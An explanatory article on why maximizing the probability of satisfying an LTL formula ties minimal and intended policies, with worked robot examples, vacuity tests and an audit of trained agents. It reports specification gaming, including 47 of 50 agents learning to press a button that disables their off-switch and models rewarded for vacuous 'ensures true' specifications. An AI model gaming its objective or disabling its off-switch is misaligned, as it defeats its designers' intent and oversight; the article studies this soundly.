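# Why maximizing the probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula does not separate minimal from intended behaviour

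## What does it mean to maximize the probability that a formula holds?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "the door eventually opens" or "the alarm never sounds". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to check computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, later adopted it to specify tasks. The designer writes a formula, and the agent looks for a way of acting that maximizes the probability that the formula is true.

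A formula is either true or false of a given course of events. The objective therefore gives the same score to any two ways of acting that satisfy the formula with equal probability, even if one is what the designer intended and the other does only the minimum the formula requires. Explaining this tie requires a model of the environment, the logic itself, and a small automaton that links the two.

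### Environments, labels and traces

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy determines which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, given the current state and any memory the agent keeps. Following a policy produces a run, an infinite sequence of states and actions. If chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different runs.

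Formulas refer to atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false at each step, rather than to states. A labelling function lists the propositions that hold in each state, and the sequence of labels along a run is its trace. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes labels as the only way a specification can refer to anything that happens inside the MDP. A formula therefore cannot express a distinction that the labels leave out.

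In a simple example, a delivery robot moves along a row of five cells: A, 1, B, 2, C. Cells A, B and C are the hatches of three rooms, and cells 1 and 2 are the corridor between them. The robot starts in cell 1. At each step it moves one cell left or right or stays put, and every move succeeds. The only proposition, s, is true whenever the robot is at any hatch. A run that begins 1, A, 1, B, 2, C has a trace that begins: nothing, s, nothing, s, nothing, s.

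### What the operators mean

LTL adds operators for time to the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The two basic operators are X ("next") and U ("until"). X φ holds if φ is true at the next step. φ U ψ holds if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that. The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for "true U φ", and G φ ("always") stands for "not F not φ".

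- F a: a holds at least once, now or later. One occurrence is enough, however late.
- GF a: at every step, a still lies ahead or holds now. In other words, a holds infinitely often. The gaps between occurrences may be of any length.
- FG a: from some step on, a holds at every step. Any finite number of failures before that step does no harm.
- G not-c: c never holds. A single occurrence makes the formula false for good.

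Familiar reinforcement learning tasks fit this notation well. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) write the task of driving a car up a hill as F p, never letting a cart's pole fall as G not-q, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as FG p. Picking up a taxi passenger and then delivering them is F(p and F q).

The designer wants the robot to keep serving the rooms indefinitely. F s would be too weak, since one visit to one hatch satisfies it. The designer therefore writes GF s, which holds when the robot is at a hatch infinitely often.

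The meaning of GF s depends on runs being infinite. Many experiments use episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, and for those Bacchiani uses a finite-trace version of the logic, in which F and G range only over the steps that remain and X φ is always false at the last step. At the last step, only that step remains, so GF s means only "the robot is at a hatch when the episode ends".

### Satisfaction probability and discounted reward

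A policy induces a probability distribution over runs. Let 1(τ ⊨ φ) be an indicator that equals 1 if the run τ satisfies the formula φ and 0 if it does not. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, define the satisfaction probability of a policy π as the expected value of this indicator:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)], with τ drawn from the runs of π.

A policy with satisfaction probability 0.9 makes the formula true in nine runs out of ten on average. A policy is probability-optimal if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability. A finite world like the robot's always has such a policy, but in continuous worlds there are cases where none exists, as Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) note in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*. Papers also differ on when a policy "satisfies" a formula. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate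 and Kroening (2018) use the word for any policy whose satisfaction probability is above zero.

The usual objective in reinforcement learning looks quite different. The agent receives a number, the reward, at each step, and maximizes the expected discounted sum

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Every step makes its own contribution, so sooner is better than later and often is better than seldom. The indicator has no running total. It gives one verdict on the whole run.

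Satisfaction probability and average progress per step can rank policies in opposite orders. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare a policy that always makes progress on the formula once every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, makes progress at every step and otherwise never makes any. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, so maximizing satisfaction probability favours the first. Average progress per step is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so maximizing it favours the second.

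We also can't tell in any finite time whether a run satisfies GF s. A robot that hasn't visited the hatch in a million steps may still go on to satisfy the formula, and one that has visited it a million times may still stop. As Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) note in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, a finite part of a run is evidence about satisfaction but not proof. This is why a learner usually trains on a substitute objective, typically a reward for reaching certain states of an automaton, and the choice of substitute also affects what it learns.

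### Why anyone would prefer a formula to a reward

The main complaint about hand-written rewards is that they are hard to get right. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) present formal languages as a response to agents that learn unintended behaviour because the reward doesn't capture what the designer meant. Littman and colleagues grant that rewards work well when every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as money or energy. It is harder to assign a value to a scuffed wall, and the right value can change with the environment.

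In their example, an agent has two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. With probability 1 − p, the second takes it to the goal without entering a bad state, and with probability p, it puts the agent in a bad state it can never leave. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. The first action has no chance of doing this, so the second is right for every p below 1.

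Now try to get the same choice out of rewards: +1 for the goal, −r for every step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The first action is worth 0.8 − r. The second is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because a penalty of r at every step forever sums to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. The second action wins only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, and no penalty works, because raising it lowers the return of the risky action more than that of the action that is certain to go wrong. The formula "not-b U g" (avoid the bad state until the goal) gives the right choice at every p, with no numbers to tune.

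The example rules out only rewards that depend solely on the environment's own states. Littman and colleagues trace the difference between the formula and such rewards to memory, because the formula includes a record of whether the agent has already hit a bad state, so a penalty can apply only once. A reward that used the same record would also work.

It can also be hard to learn a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying a formula. Suppose the task is G g, staying in a good state forever, and each of two actions keeps the agent there with some probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1 for one action and slightly below 1 for the other, an agent that always takes the second action will eventually leave the good state and fail the task. Yet no fixed number of trials is always enough to tell the two actions apart. Littman and colleagues conclude that plain LTL is too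 sensitive to such small differences to suit learning. Perez and colleagues are more optimistic and give an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of samples, provided that the learner also has a bound on how long runs take to settle into their long-run pattern.

An LTL formula specifies exactly which traces count as success, but those may not be the traces the designer intended.

### From the formula to an automaton

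An agent cannot inspect an infinite trace, but it can track the trace's progress through a finite automaton. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some of them accepting. It reads a trace one label at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts the trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. For every LTL formula there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Some formulas, such as FG a, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the current state and label always determine the next state. The usual remedy is a limit-deterministic automaton, which may guess at certain moments (for FG a, that the last failure of a has passed) but is deterministic once it enters the part that contains the accepting states.

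The automaton for GF s is deterministic. It has two states, q0 and q1, and q1 is accepting. From either state, it moves to q1 if s is true and to q0 if s is false, so it visits q1 infinitely often exactly when s is true infinitely often. The first example of a Büchi automaton in the lecture slides *LTL→BA via Very Weak Alternating BA* (2017) has the same shape.

The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. Each state of this product MDP pairs the robot's location with the automaton's current state. The environment determines the actions and probabilities, and the labels determine how the automaton moves. For the robot, the rows for cells 1, A and B are as follows.

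| Current pair | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, q0) | (A, q1) | (1, q0) | (B, q1) |
| (A, q1) | no cell | (A, q1) | (1, q0) |
| (B, q1) | (1, q0) | (B, q1) | (2, q0) |

Cells 2 and C follow the same pattern. Five cells and two automaton states make ten pairs, but the robot can reach only five of them. For example, it never reaches the pair (A, q0), because a robot that arrives at A has just seen s. For this formula, the product is therefore the original building with the three hatches marked as accepting. A formula such as "GF a and GF b" needs more than marked cells, because its automaton has to track which of the two is still outstanding.

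Papers differ on whether the automaton reads the label of the cell the agent enters, as in the table, or of the cell it leaves, as in Jackermeier and Abate. The second convention delays acceptance by one step but doesn't change any satisfaction probability. Jackermeier and Abate also note that in practice there is no need to build the whole product. The agent can update the automaton's state as it moves and treat the cell and automaton state together as its current state. A policy that depends only on this pair has all the memory the formula requires.

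### Solving a known MDP in two stages

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, a method from the verification of probabilistic systems finds the best policy exactly. The method uses end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some actions allowed in each, such that no allowed action can lead out of the set and the agent can get from any state in it to any other. Hahn and colleagues cite two facts about end components. Once inside one, an agent has a strategy that stays there forever, visits every state and tries every allowed action. Under any strategy, the agent's run settles into some end component with probability 1. Long-run behaviour therefore depends on which end component the agent finishes in and what it does there.

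*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) defines an end component as accepting if it contains an accepting transition (or an accepting state, when states are marked instead of transitions). In the robot's product, cell 1 with the single action "stay" is an end component, but not an accepting one. All five reachable pairs, with every move allowed, form an accepting end component. The definition guarantees only that the agent can satisfy the formula from inside the component, so a robot that is free to move through the whole building can still remain in the corridor forever.

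*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) spells out the method for robots. It first searches the graph for the accepting end components that are not part of a larger one. It then finds the policy most likely to reach any of them, and the probability that this policy does so equals the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. A linear program computes this maximum by assigning each product state p a number x(p). The number is 1 inside the accepting end components and 0 wherever the agent can no longer reach one. In every other state, x(p) must be at least the expected value of x at the next state, for each available action. The smallest numbers that meet these conditions are the maximum probabilities.

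Suppose instead that the robot starts in a loading bay outside the building. A ramp leads to cell 1 with probability 0.9 and drops the robot permanently into a stairwell with probability 0.1. A detour of four cells leads to cell 1 without risk. Since x = 0 in the stairwell and x = 1 in cell 1, the ramp gives a probability of 0.9 and the detour gives 1, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same if the detour were four hundred cells long, because the number of steps does not appear in the program. If the detour were closed, the best attainable probability would be 0.9.

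Ding and colleagues apply the method to a simulated indoor robot whose formula, much like the delivery robot's, begins with GF pickup, which requires the robot to collect jobs infinitely often. Further clauses forbid a new pickup until the robot has observed the event required by the current job, and one of those events appears on only 80 per cent of visits. The paper uses a Rabin automaton, a relative of the Büchi automaton that can also list states a run may visit only finitely often. The environment has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so their product has 780 states. It contains one maximal accepting end component.

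For the five-cell building, the first stage returns all five reachable pairs, and the second assigns each of them the value 1 because the robot starts inside this set. There, the robot only has to keep returning to an accepting state. Ding and colleagues have it rotate through all the allowed actions, a method meant to work in any component. Visiting A, B and C in an endless loop would also meet this requirement, and so would driving to A and parking there.

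## Why do minimal and intended behaviours receive the same score?

A robot that parks at hatch A and a robot that tours the three rooms forever both satisfy GF s with probability 1. The objective gives every satisfying run the same value, and a policy's score is the average value of its runs, so the two policies get the same score.

### From runs to policies

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an objective, whether a reward or a formula, as a function κ that assigns a number to every infinite run w. A policy's value is the expected value of κ(w) over the runs it produces. For discounted reward, κ(w) is the discounted sum, so two runs that both reach the goal differ in value if one gets there sooner. For a formula φ, κ(w) is 1 if w satisfies φ and 0 otherwise, so a run in which the robot serves every room promptly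 and a run that barely satisfies the formula both get 1.

Taking the expectation gives

V(π) = 1 · Pr(w ⊨ φ) + 0 · Pr(w ⊭ φ) = Pr(π ⊨ φ).

V(π) is the total probability of the runs that satisfy φ, so shifting probability from one satisfying run to another leaves it unchanged. If the robot tosses a coin at the start, parks on heads and tours on tails, its score is still 1, whatever the bias of the coin. Any two different policies with the top score can be mixed in this way to produce infinitely many.

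Two policies with satisfaction probability 0.7 tie as well, but if 0.7 is not the maximum, an optimizer can still improve on both. At the maximum there is nothing left to improve. Shah and colleagues define the set of policies that share the maximum as

Π* = {π ∈ Π : Pr(π ⊨ φ) = max over π′ ∈ Π of Pr(π′ ⊨ φ)},

where Π contains all the policies under consideration. This is the tied set. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, define the same set and search it for the policy with the lowest cost. For them the tie is useful: the formula specifies the task, and cost only has to choose among policies that are equally likely to accomplish it. Without a cost or some other second criterion, every member of the set is an equally correct answer.

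Researchers in synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification, have long treated this as a defect. Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, point out that true-or-false correctness does not guarantee a system's quality. They call this a crucial drawback because designers will give up manual design only if synthesis produces systems that are about as good.

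### How much freedom a formula leaves

Suppose a run of the robot satisfies GF s, and we replace any thousand consecutive steps with another thousand that begin and end in the same cells. The new run also satisfies the formula, because the robot still reaches a hatch infinitely often afterwards. No finite stretch of a run affects whether it satisfies GF s.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) work with a class of such formulas called absolute liveness specifications. If a trace satisfies one of them, it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added to the front. The class includes F a, GF a and FG a, but not G not-c, because a single c at the front makes it false. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the best attainable probability for a formula in this class is either 0 or 1.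 The agent can always recover from a bad start, so if it can satisfy the formula at all, it can do so with certainty. In the five-cell building, the tied set for GF s therefore contains every policy that is certain to keep returning to a hatch, whatever else it does.

Accepting end components extend this freedom to formulas that include prohibitions. Within such a component, the agent can take any allowed action without lowering its probability of satisfying the formula, as long as it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Random behaviour is enough to guarantee this. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) notes that an agent visits every state of the component infinitely often if it gives every allowed action a nonzero probability. That probability can be one half or one in a billion.

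Voloshin, Le and colleagues give an example in which a component contains two loops. One has two steps with a cost of 4 each and misses the accepting state. The other is longer, passes through the accepting state, and has two steps with a cost of 7 each. An agent that chooses evenly between the loops has an average cost of about 5 per step. An agent that always takes the shorter loop lowers this to 4, but it never visits the accepting state, so its satisfaction probability is 0. If it instead takes the longer loop with a small probability η each time, its satisfaction probability is 1, and its average cost gets arbitrarily close to 4 as η shrinks. The satisfaction probability is 1 for every η above zero, so a policy with a tiny η gets the same score as one that always takes the longer loop.

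Policies that tie for the highest probability of satisfying a formula can behave differently. For example, a robot that wanders at random and one that repeats the same step forever can both be optimal. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) looks for the policy whose behaviour is hardest to predict among those that carry out the task.

### Park, Round and Late

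Three policies for the delivery robot make the tie concrete. All start in cell 1 at step 0.

- **Park** moves to A and stays there.
- **Round** visits the rooms in turn. Its route is 1, A, 1, B, 2, C, 2, B, 1, A and so on. This is what the designer wanted.
- **Late** follows the same route as Round but waits in the corridor before every hatch, so that it reaches one only at steps 100, 200, 300 and so on.

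| Policy | Steps at which s holds | Long-run share of steps with s | Rooms served | Probability of GF s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1, 2, 3, … | 1 | A | 1 |
| Round | 1, 3, 5, … | 1/2 | A, B, C | 1 |
| Late | 100, 200, 300, … | 1/100 | A, B, C | 1 |

Adding a reward to the objective simply for s holding more often, or less often, would not put Round first, because Round's share in the third column lies between Park's and Late's. Favouring more s would rank Park above Round, and favouring less would rank Late above it.

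Round also needs more memory than satisfying the formula does. In cell 1, the robot has to remember whether it is going to A or to B, and the automaton's state doesn't include that. A deterministic policy that depends only on the cell and the automaton state always turns the same way in cell 1, so it can't follow Round's route. Shah and colleagues, like many others, search only among policies that depend on the cell and the automaton state, but they allow random choices. They note that such policies can attain the highest probability whenever any policy can, but this doesn't guarantee that they can satisfy the formula in the same way. These policies include Park but not Round. The closest substitute for Round turns left or right at random, which serves all three rooms infinitely often but in no fixed order. They also include a random version of Late. If the robot leaves a corridor cell with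 probability 1/99 at each step, it reaches a hatch once in 100 steps on average and satisfies GF s with probability 1.

Park and Round tie because both satisfy GF s, but their traces differ, so a stricter formula over s could separate them. A robot that shuttles between A and cell 1 produces the trace nothing, s, nothing, s, which is the same as Round's. No formula over s or other grading of the trace could separate shuttling from Round, so the designer would need labels that distinguish the hatches.

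### Too little and too late

Park is never late, but it gives two rooms no service at all. Late does everything that Round does, but too late. Fixing one fault need not fix the other. A formula that names each room separately would exclude Park but leave Late in the tied set, and a limit on the time between hatch visits would exclude Late but leave Park in it.

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar pair of faults in an arbiter, a device that grants clients access to a shared resource. The specification is that every request eventually leads to a grant and that no two clients hold a grant at once. An arbiter that ignores the requests and hands out grants in rotation satisfies this specification. So does one that responds to requests but takes arbitrarily long to do so. In a smaller version with one client,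 a grant must come at the time of the request or one step later, and three machines comply. One grants at every step, one grants immediately and only when there is a request, and one delays its answer whenever it can. They correspond roughly to Park, Round and Late.

Bloem and colleagues hold that unnecessary grants and slow grants need separate penalties. They also find that there may be no limit on how late a grant can be. If every request only has to lead to a grant eventually, a machine can issue a grant every k steps for any k, and a machine with a larger k issues fewer. So no finite-memory machine issues the fewest grants, because another always issues fewer. Late's gap of 100 steps could likewise be a thousand or a million.

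In the product MDP, Park's behaviour is a loop of length one, the pair (A, q1) with the action "stay". It is an accepting cycle because it passes through an accepting state at every step, but it is a trivial one because it does almost nothing of what the designer wanted. Shah and colleagues define accepting cycles in the automaton itself, as sequences of transitions that start and end at accepting states. They call a cycle minimal if it contains no smaller loop at any other state. Late's cycle is not minimal, because the automaton loops at q0 while the robot waits in the corridor. Park's cycle is minimal, so requiring minimality rules out waiting but not doing too little.

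The environment and the formula together determine which cycles an agent can use. In the same paper's task with coloured regions, one cycle of the automaton requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at once. These regions don't overlap, so no agent can follow that cycle. Park likewise depends on the robot being able to stand still at a hatch. Without the action "stay", the shortest accepting cycle would be the shuttle between A and cell 1.

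Jackermeier and Abate use "trivial" for a more benign case, tasks that an agent can complete in finite time, such as F a. For these tasks, the automaton ends in a single accepting state that loops to itself. Nothing the agent does later can undo the success, so this cycle is trivial however well or badly the agent behaved before reaching it.

### The cheapest way to satisfy four formulas

Each formula has a minimal witness, a satisfying behaviour that demands as little as possible from the agent. Comparing the minimal witnesses of a few formulas shows which fault each operator allows.

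For F a, the agent only has to make a true once and can do anything before and afterwards. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020), which concerns formulas over finite traces, uses this freedom in a proof. The proof adds an action to the environment that ends the run, and the optimal policy takes it at some point after the formula holds. Replacing this action with any available action from the original environment gives a policy for that environment with the same satisfaction probability.

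An agent can satisfy GF a with little effort in two ways, and which takes less depends on whether the effort lies in moving or in being at a. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate both with two states, one labelled a. The agent can stay at a forever, as Park does, or it can spend k steps in the other state before each visit to a. The wait k can be arbitrarily large. It can even grow without bound, so that the share of time at a falls to zero while the formula remains true with certainty. A policy with such growing waits needs unlimited memory to count them.

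When the formula is FG a, parking is the intended behaviour. A controller that swings up a pendulum and keeps it there does exactly what FG up requires. A minimal policy differs from it only in how long it takes to start, and may let the pendulum hang for a year first. FG a is stronger than GF a because it implies it. Park satisfies FG s, which Round does not. As far as s is concerned, Park therefore does more than the designer asked for with GF s.

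A disjunction such as (FG a) ∨ F b lets the agent choose between tasks. The automaton that Jackermeier and Abate draw for it has two accepting states, one that the agent reaches as soon as b occurs and another where it can stay only while a holds at every step. Suppose b means "the parcel has arrived" and a means "the robot is at its charging dock", which the designer included as a fallback for days when delivery is impossible. A robot that drives straight to the dock and stays there satisfies the formula with probability 1, and F b plays no part in making it true. Vacuity tests are designed to detect such unused subformulas.

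Implications carry the same risk, because "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. A robot given the rule "if a parcel is waiting at the hatch, deliver it" can comply by keeping parcels away from the hatch. Almagor and Kupferman mention this as a known annoyance in synthesis, where a system may meet its specification by making the assumption about its surroundings false.

### Where the tie ends

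Minimal and intended behaviours receive the same score only when they satisfy the formula with equal probability. If the probabilities differ at all, the policy with the higher probability ranks above the other, however it otherwise behaves.

Suppose the robot starts outside the building and can choose between two doors. The north door leads to cell 1, where the robot can follow Round, but the robot has a 0.001 probability of falling into a pit on the way in and never getting out. The south door leads to a closet with one hatch, where the robot can only stand still, and the probability of falling into a similar pit on the way in is 0.0005. Going north and following Round satisfies GF s with probability 0.999, while going south satisfies it with probability 0.9995. A policy that maximizes satisfaction probability therefore goes south, leaving three rooms without service to gain an average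 of one extra success in 2,000 runs. Faster or more thorough service in the building would not change this, because the score doesn't measure quality of service.

The same strictness also matters for safety, since it explains why "not-b U g" gave the right choice for every p in the example with the bad state. Voloshin and colleagues deliberately build on it in their work on eventual discounting. Like Hahn and colleagues, they compare a choice that is certain to satisfy the formula with a risky one that visits an accepting state more often. The certain choice maximizes satisfaction probability however close to 1 the risky choice's probability is, because the number of steps between visits does not affect that probability. In Jackermeier and Abate's version of the example, the probabilities are 1 and 0.99.

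A learner that estimates probabilities from samples may not detect a small difference. If it counts falls into the pit, it needs about 24,000 runs of each policy to separate 0.9995 from 0.999 by two standard errors. With far fewer runs, the two doors look equally good, and the learner's choice between them is close to arbitrary.

Recurring risks have the opposite effect and can turn an exact tie into an extreme ranking. Suppose each move between cells, which has so far always succeeded, now has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the robot in the corridor for good. Round moves forever, and the probability that the robot hasn't jammed after n moves is 0.999999ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. Round's satisfaction probability is therefore 0, and so is Late's. Park moves once, so its probability is 0.999999. No allowed action can lead out of an end component, so end components can no longer include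 moves between cells. The only accepting ones left are single hatches with the action "stay", and the tied set consists of the policies that make one move to a hatch and remain there.

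## Do learners satisfy formulas trivially in practice, and how can one check?

Learners sometimes satisfy a formula while leaving one of its clauses unused. The most direct evidence is an audit by Bacchiani, which covers only small environments. Its central test comes from model checking, which automatically verifies whether a system satisfies a formula.

### The vacuity test

The formula G(request → F grant) means that every request eventually leads to a grant. It holds on any trace without requests, even if the system could never grant anything. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction.

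Beer, Ben-David and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of vacuous satisfaction in 1997. Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* that a formula holds vacuously in a system if some part of the formula can be modified in any way and the system still satisfies the formula.

We cannot try every modification, but Kupferman and Vardi showed that for a part that occurs once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. This is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if it is under an odd number. Since "request → F grant" is short for "not request, or F grant", it needs two tests, one replacing "request" with "true" and one replacing "grant" with "false".

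- Replace grant with false. The formula becomes G not-request. If the trace still satisfies it, grant did no work.
- Replace request with true. The formula becomes GF grant. If the trace still satisfies it, request did no work.

| Trace | G not-request | GF grant | Part that did no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests and no grants | holds | fails | grant |
| One request, one grant two steps later, then nothing | fails | fails | none |
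| One request, and a grant at every step | fails | holds | request |

In the last row, the system ignores requests, like the arbiter that hands out grants in rotation. Ball and Kupferman show that, for runs that end in a loop, the test takes only polynomial time when it treats each occurrence of a part of the formula separately.

They also distinguish two reasons why a set of tests may pass vacuously. If no execution of the system could make the idle clause matter, the system or the specification needs to be re-examined. If the tests merely never triggered the clause, more tests may be enough. Similarly, when a learned policy satisfies a formula vacuously, the environment may have kept the clause idle, or the policy may have avoided triggering it.

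### The FrozenLake experiment

FrozenLake is a standard grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added an optional activation square and a place to reset, and used the formula

F goal ∧ G not-hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and later visits the reset. The other avoids the activation square, so the last clause is true only because act never happens. Both routes satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same task reward. One can tell them apart by replacing reset with false in the last clause. The clause then becomes G not-act, which only the route that avoids the activation square satisfies.

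A policy may produce many different runs, so Bacchiani applies the test to those that satisfy the formula and computes the share that would still satisfy it after the replacement. This share, the vacuity score, is 1 if the clause never mattered in a successful run and 0 if it always did. It is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

Bacchiani then compares the score with two baselines. The first, the environmental floor, is the lowest score any policy can have while keeping its satisfaction probability above a chosen level. In FrozenLake the floor for the reset clause is 0, so the map does not force an agent to leave the clause idle. The second is the average score of trained policies whose satisfaction probability differs from the agent's by at most 0.02 and whose task reward differs by at most 5 per cent of the possible range.

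The agents learned with tabular Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. They trained 50 times with each of three kinds of reward, using different random seeds. The table gives the average difference between a policy's vacuity score and that of comparable policies.

| Reward | Mean difference in vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end if the formula holds | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
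| The same, plus shaping for progress towards acceptance | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
| Ordinary task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |

When the reward was given only at the end, 44 of the 50 policies left the reset clause idle more often than comparable policies did. Shaping had the opposite effect. But the two rewards have the same optimal policies, because all the shaping terms cancel over an episode except a final one that depends only on whether the formula held. The difference must therefore come from how training selects among equally good policies.

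### The other environments

In a version of the Taxi task, a maintenance warning obliges the agent to return to a particular place. Every trained policy avoided the warning, so the obligation never applied. In OfficeWorld, where an agent delivers coffee and mail, every policy took a route around the decorations it had to avoid. Bacchiani classes both results as fixed by the environment, a label that requires either a computed lower bound or the same outcome in all trained policies. For Taxi, the reported evidence is that every policy avoided the warning, with only five seeds per reward. That alone does not show that the map left no alternative.

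A second OfficeWorld formula lets the agent collect coffee and mail in either order. All 300 policies in the comparison satisfied it with probability 1 and earned the same task reward, and each order went unused in about half of them. This vacuity is harmless because the designer allowed either order. In a simulated water tank, by contrast, the controller has to switch modes to keep the level within bounds, and the clauses about switching were never satisfied trivially.

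In other experiments, some rewards did not reliably produce a satisfying policy, so there was little to compare for vacuity. In a 9-by-9 grid where the agent must visit coloured cells, the reward given at the end produced no satisfying policy in 28 attempts, even with two million episodes, while shaping succeeded in all 28. In a task about safe interruption, 47 of 50 agents trained on the task reward alone learned to press a button that disables their off-switch, while agents trained on the formula never pressed it. A low satisfaction probability is already enough to detect failures of this kind.

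### Testing whether a clause influenced training

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining, and comparing the policies can mislead. If one formula implies another, any policy that satisfies the stronger one with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. For example, a policy of parking satisfies FG s with certainty and therefore GF s too, so a robot trained on either formula may end up parked. If the two training runs produce different policies, the learners may simply have happened to reach different optimal policies.

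Many published formulas also fail more basic checks. Bacchiani examined the 4,526 subformula occurrences in 173 published task specifications and asked whether weakening each one would give a usable experiment. Only 631 passed. Some of the others failed because weakening two different parts gave the same formula.

A valid experiment needs objectives that no single policy can perfectly satisfy together. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the activation square and 50 to avoid it, with the same task reward for both groups. Every agent learned its objective, and the distributions of states the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain (a distance of 0.618, where chance rarely gives more than 0.026). So formulas can influence an agent's behaviour, but comparing a formula with a weakened version often can't show this, because one policy can satisfy both.

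### How far one audit carries

The FrozenLake result persisted when Bacchiani multiplied the reward by 0.1 and by 10, changed the learning settings, and used a different learning algorithm. But it is the only case in which training caused policies with equal satisfaction and equal task reward to use a clause to different degrees, and the activation square is there to make that difference possible. The figures measure differences between policies, not the share of policies that satisfy a formula vacuously.

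All the environments are finite and small enough for exact calculation, and the episodes end after a fixed number of steps. The audit therefore gives no evidence about how often a neural network trained on an infinite task settles into a trivial accepting cycle. It does show that learners can leave a clause idle even when they have an equally good way to use it, and that the choice of reward changes how often this happens.

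### What the vacuity test misses

Park passes the vacuity test, as do Round, Late and every other policy that satisfies GF s. Replacing s with false gives GF false, which no trace satisfies, so the truth of the formula depends on s. Bacchiani treats occurrences on which the whole formula depends as sanity checks and does not count them as evidence.

A broader search for stronger formulas would flag Park, because Park also satisfies FG s. But it would also flag Round, because Round's trace satisfies "at every step, s holds now or at the next step". Every run satisfies some formula stronger than the one the designer wrote, so a test that flags all such cases would flag every run.

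Researchers in synthesis have met the same limit. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* proposes building systems that satisfy their specification non-vacuously, because incomplete specifications often produce systems the designer did not intend. *Vacuity in synthesis* conjectures that non-vacuous systems are likely to be closer to the designer's intent, but adds that a system can be technically non-vacuous and still less interesting than others that satisfy the same specification.

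The designer can detect Park only by measuring something the formula leaves out. The table shows counts of what each policy does in steps 1 to 800. It includes the shuttle between A and cell 1, whose trace over s is identical to Round's.

| Policy | Visits to A, B, C | Longest time a room waits | Length of the repeating loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 800, 0, 0 | B and C never served | 1 |
| Shuttle | 400, 0, 0 | B and C never served | 2 |
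| Round | 100, 200, 100 | 8 steps | 8 |
| Late | 2, 4, 2 | 400 steps | 400 |

Counting visits to each room exposes Park and the shuttle. Measuring waiting times exposes both of these and Late. Loop length also helps if the designer knows the map. The shortest closed route through all three rooms takes eight steps, so a shorter loop must leave out a room, and a much longer one means delay. A policy that acts at random has no fixed loop, but average visits and waiting times still work as checks. All of these can be determined from a finite run, unlike whether GF s holds.

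It also helps to train several policies and compare those with equal satisfaction probability, because a single policy shows only one member of the tied set. If one training run in twenty produces a behaviour, five runs have a 23 per cent chance of showing it at least once, and fifty have a 92 per cent chance. Varying the reward matters too, because repeated runs with one reward sample only what that reward tends to produce. In FrozenLake, training agents only with shaping would have given too favourable a picture of how often agents use the reset clause.

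If the environment is known and finite, the designer can calculate the range before training. A linear program like the one behind Bacchiani's floor could find the fewest visits to room B that any policy with near-maximal satisfaction probability makes in 800 steps. For GF s, that minimum is zero.

### SpecRL and the reward for empty specifications

A related problem arises when a language model writes the specification. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to add specifications to finished programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks whether the program meets its specification, but not whether the specification is useful. For example, every program meets the annotation "ensures true", because it places no constraint on the output. Here the program is fixed and the specification varies, the reverse of an agent learning to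 satisfy a given formula, but the yes-or-no verdict similarly fails to separate trivial solutions from useful ones.

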